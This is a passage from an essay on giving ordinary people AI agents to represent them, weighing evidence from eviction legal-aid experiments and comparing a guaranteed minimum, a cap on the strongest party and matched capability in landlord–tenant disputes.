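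Another commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful, publicly run AI representative that follows that citizen's values. These representatives would debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. This would answer Kulveit's point about unequal computing power only if the government also banned the unrestricted use of private agents. Otherwise, rich people could buy stronger agents, and reckless people could gain an advantage by supervising theirs less.

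Such a system would give whoever ran it enormous power. A critic of Greenblatt's essay warned that a government might impose a reasonable-sounding rule that every AI representative must obey the law above its user, and then rewrite the law. Another reader replied that powerful people are not a single group, and that rival parties and companies would each have a reason to stop the others from capturing the system. This rivalry is a safeguard while the rivals are roughly equal in power, but it would fail if one party controlled the courts and the computers.

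The same critic argued that AI representatives would arrive too early or too late. While AI is still fairly weak, a company's skilled staff will use it better than ordinary people do. Once it is strong enough for users' skill not to matter, people may already have lost their jobs and their bargaining power. This argument is more convincing for a long fight over legislation than for everyday disputes. Few Medicare Advantage patients appeal denials, though most who do win, so even a weak agent could help by telling more of them to appeal.

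The critic's last question, what a worker's representative could bargain with if machines can do everything she does, is harder to answer. A representative can help her use her savings, her legal rights and her vote, but it can't make anyone need her work. An entitlement is therefore worth most while people still have other sources of influence, as Greenblatt recognised when he wrote that representatives would have to come early.

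### What legal aid shows about limited help

Researchers have already tested how much legal help a weaker party needs. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), James Greiner, Cassandra Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy reported a randomised study of tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court. All the tenants could get limited help, such as instruction on the process and assistance with court forms. The researchers randomly chose some of them to be offered a lawyer who would handle the whole case.

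About two-thirds of the tenants with that offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases mainly about money, they also gained payments or rent reductions worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months' rent for tenants with limited help. The study covered only 129 cases, so the true effect on keeping a home could plausibly be from about 17 to 50 percentage points.

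The limited help looks a lot like a short course followed by a chatbot subscription. Both leave the tenant to notice deadlines, choose a strategy and negotiate with the landlord's lawyer. An agent that did most of this for her would be closer to full representation, though it couldn't appear in court for her.

But full representation doesn't always do better. The same researchers ran a similar experiment in a Massachusetts housing court, where tenants who weren't offered full representation could get help from a lawyer who was there for the day. They found no clear difference between the two groups in how many tenants kept their homes. The courts and the lawyers differed between the two experiments, so nobody can be sure why the results differed. One plausible reason is that a few minutes with a lawyer at the right moment can provide much of the benefit of full representation. An entitlement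 might therefore help a tenant more by giving her a capable agent on the day of her hearing than a modest one all year.

The legal-aid lawyers in the district court study also sought out tenants and selected cases in which they thought a lawyer would help, so a government that offers everyone an AI agent would probably see a smaller average benefit. AI could still reach people whom legal aid can't. New York City passed a law in 2017 giving low-income tenants a right to a lawyer, but many later went without one because there were too few.

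### A minimum, a cap or matched capability

A guaranteed minimum is one way to reduce the disadvantage of people with weak AI. A government could also cap the AI that the strongest party may use, or require both sides in a dispute to have comparable systems.

| Policy | Loss it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | A person misses an appeal, a discount or a legal right because she has no competent help | The other side may still have a better agent |
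| Cap on the strongest party | One party overwhelms a court, a consultation or a booking system | The other side may still have no agent |
| Matched capability | A person loses a dispute because her opponent's agent is better | She may still have less money and fewer alternatives |

A guaranteed minimum of AI assistance would help most with tasks that have a fixed standard, such as filling in a benefits form correctly, and less when people compete for the same flat. It wouldn't stop wealth from growing faster for some people than for others, which is a matter for taxes. Nor would it help people who don't want an agent, or infants and others who can't direct one.

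American federal courts already cap parts of civil litigation. Each side can normally question no more than ten witnesses before trial and send the other side no more than 25 written questions. A similar limit on filings would stop a landlord's AI agents from overwhelming a tenant with documents. The landlord could still use the best model available to write the few documents he was allowed. Limiting the model itself would be much harder to enforce, since officials can count pages but can't easily tell how much computing went into them. It could also block useful work, such as predicting when the boilers in his buildings will fail.

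Matching comes closest to answering Kulveit's first objection, because the help the weaker party gets grows with the stronger party's spending. The main difficulty is deciding which spending to count. Suppose a landlord with 500 flats pays $100,000 to train an agent on rent negotiations, then spends $3 on computing for each lease. A rule that matched only the spending on each lease would give each tenant $3, while one that also counted a share of the training would give each tenant $203. That wouldn't buy one tenant a specially trained agent, but all 500 could pay for one if they pooled the money.

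This kind of matching works best when a court or tribunal is involved, because it can examine what each side used and delay the case until the tenant has help. A lease renewal usually isn't a formal dispute. The landlord sends an offer, the tenant signs it, and no official learns that their agents were unequal. A law could treat a large landlord's renewal offers as disputes from the start, but it would also cover millions of leases that the two sides would have agreed on anyway.
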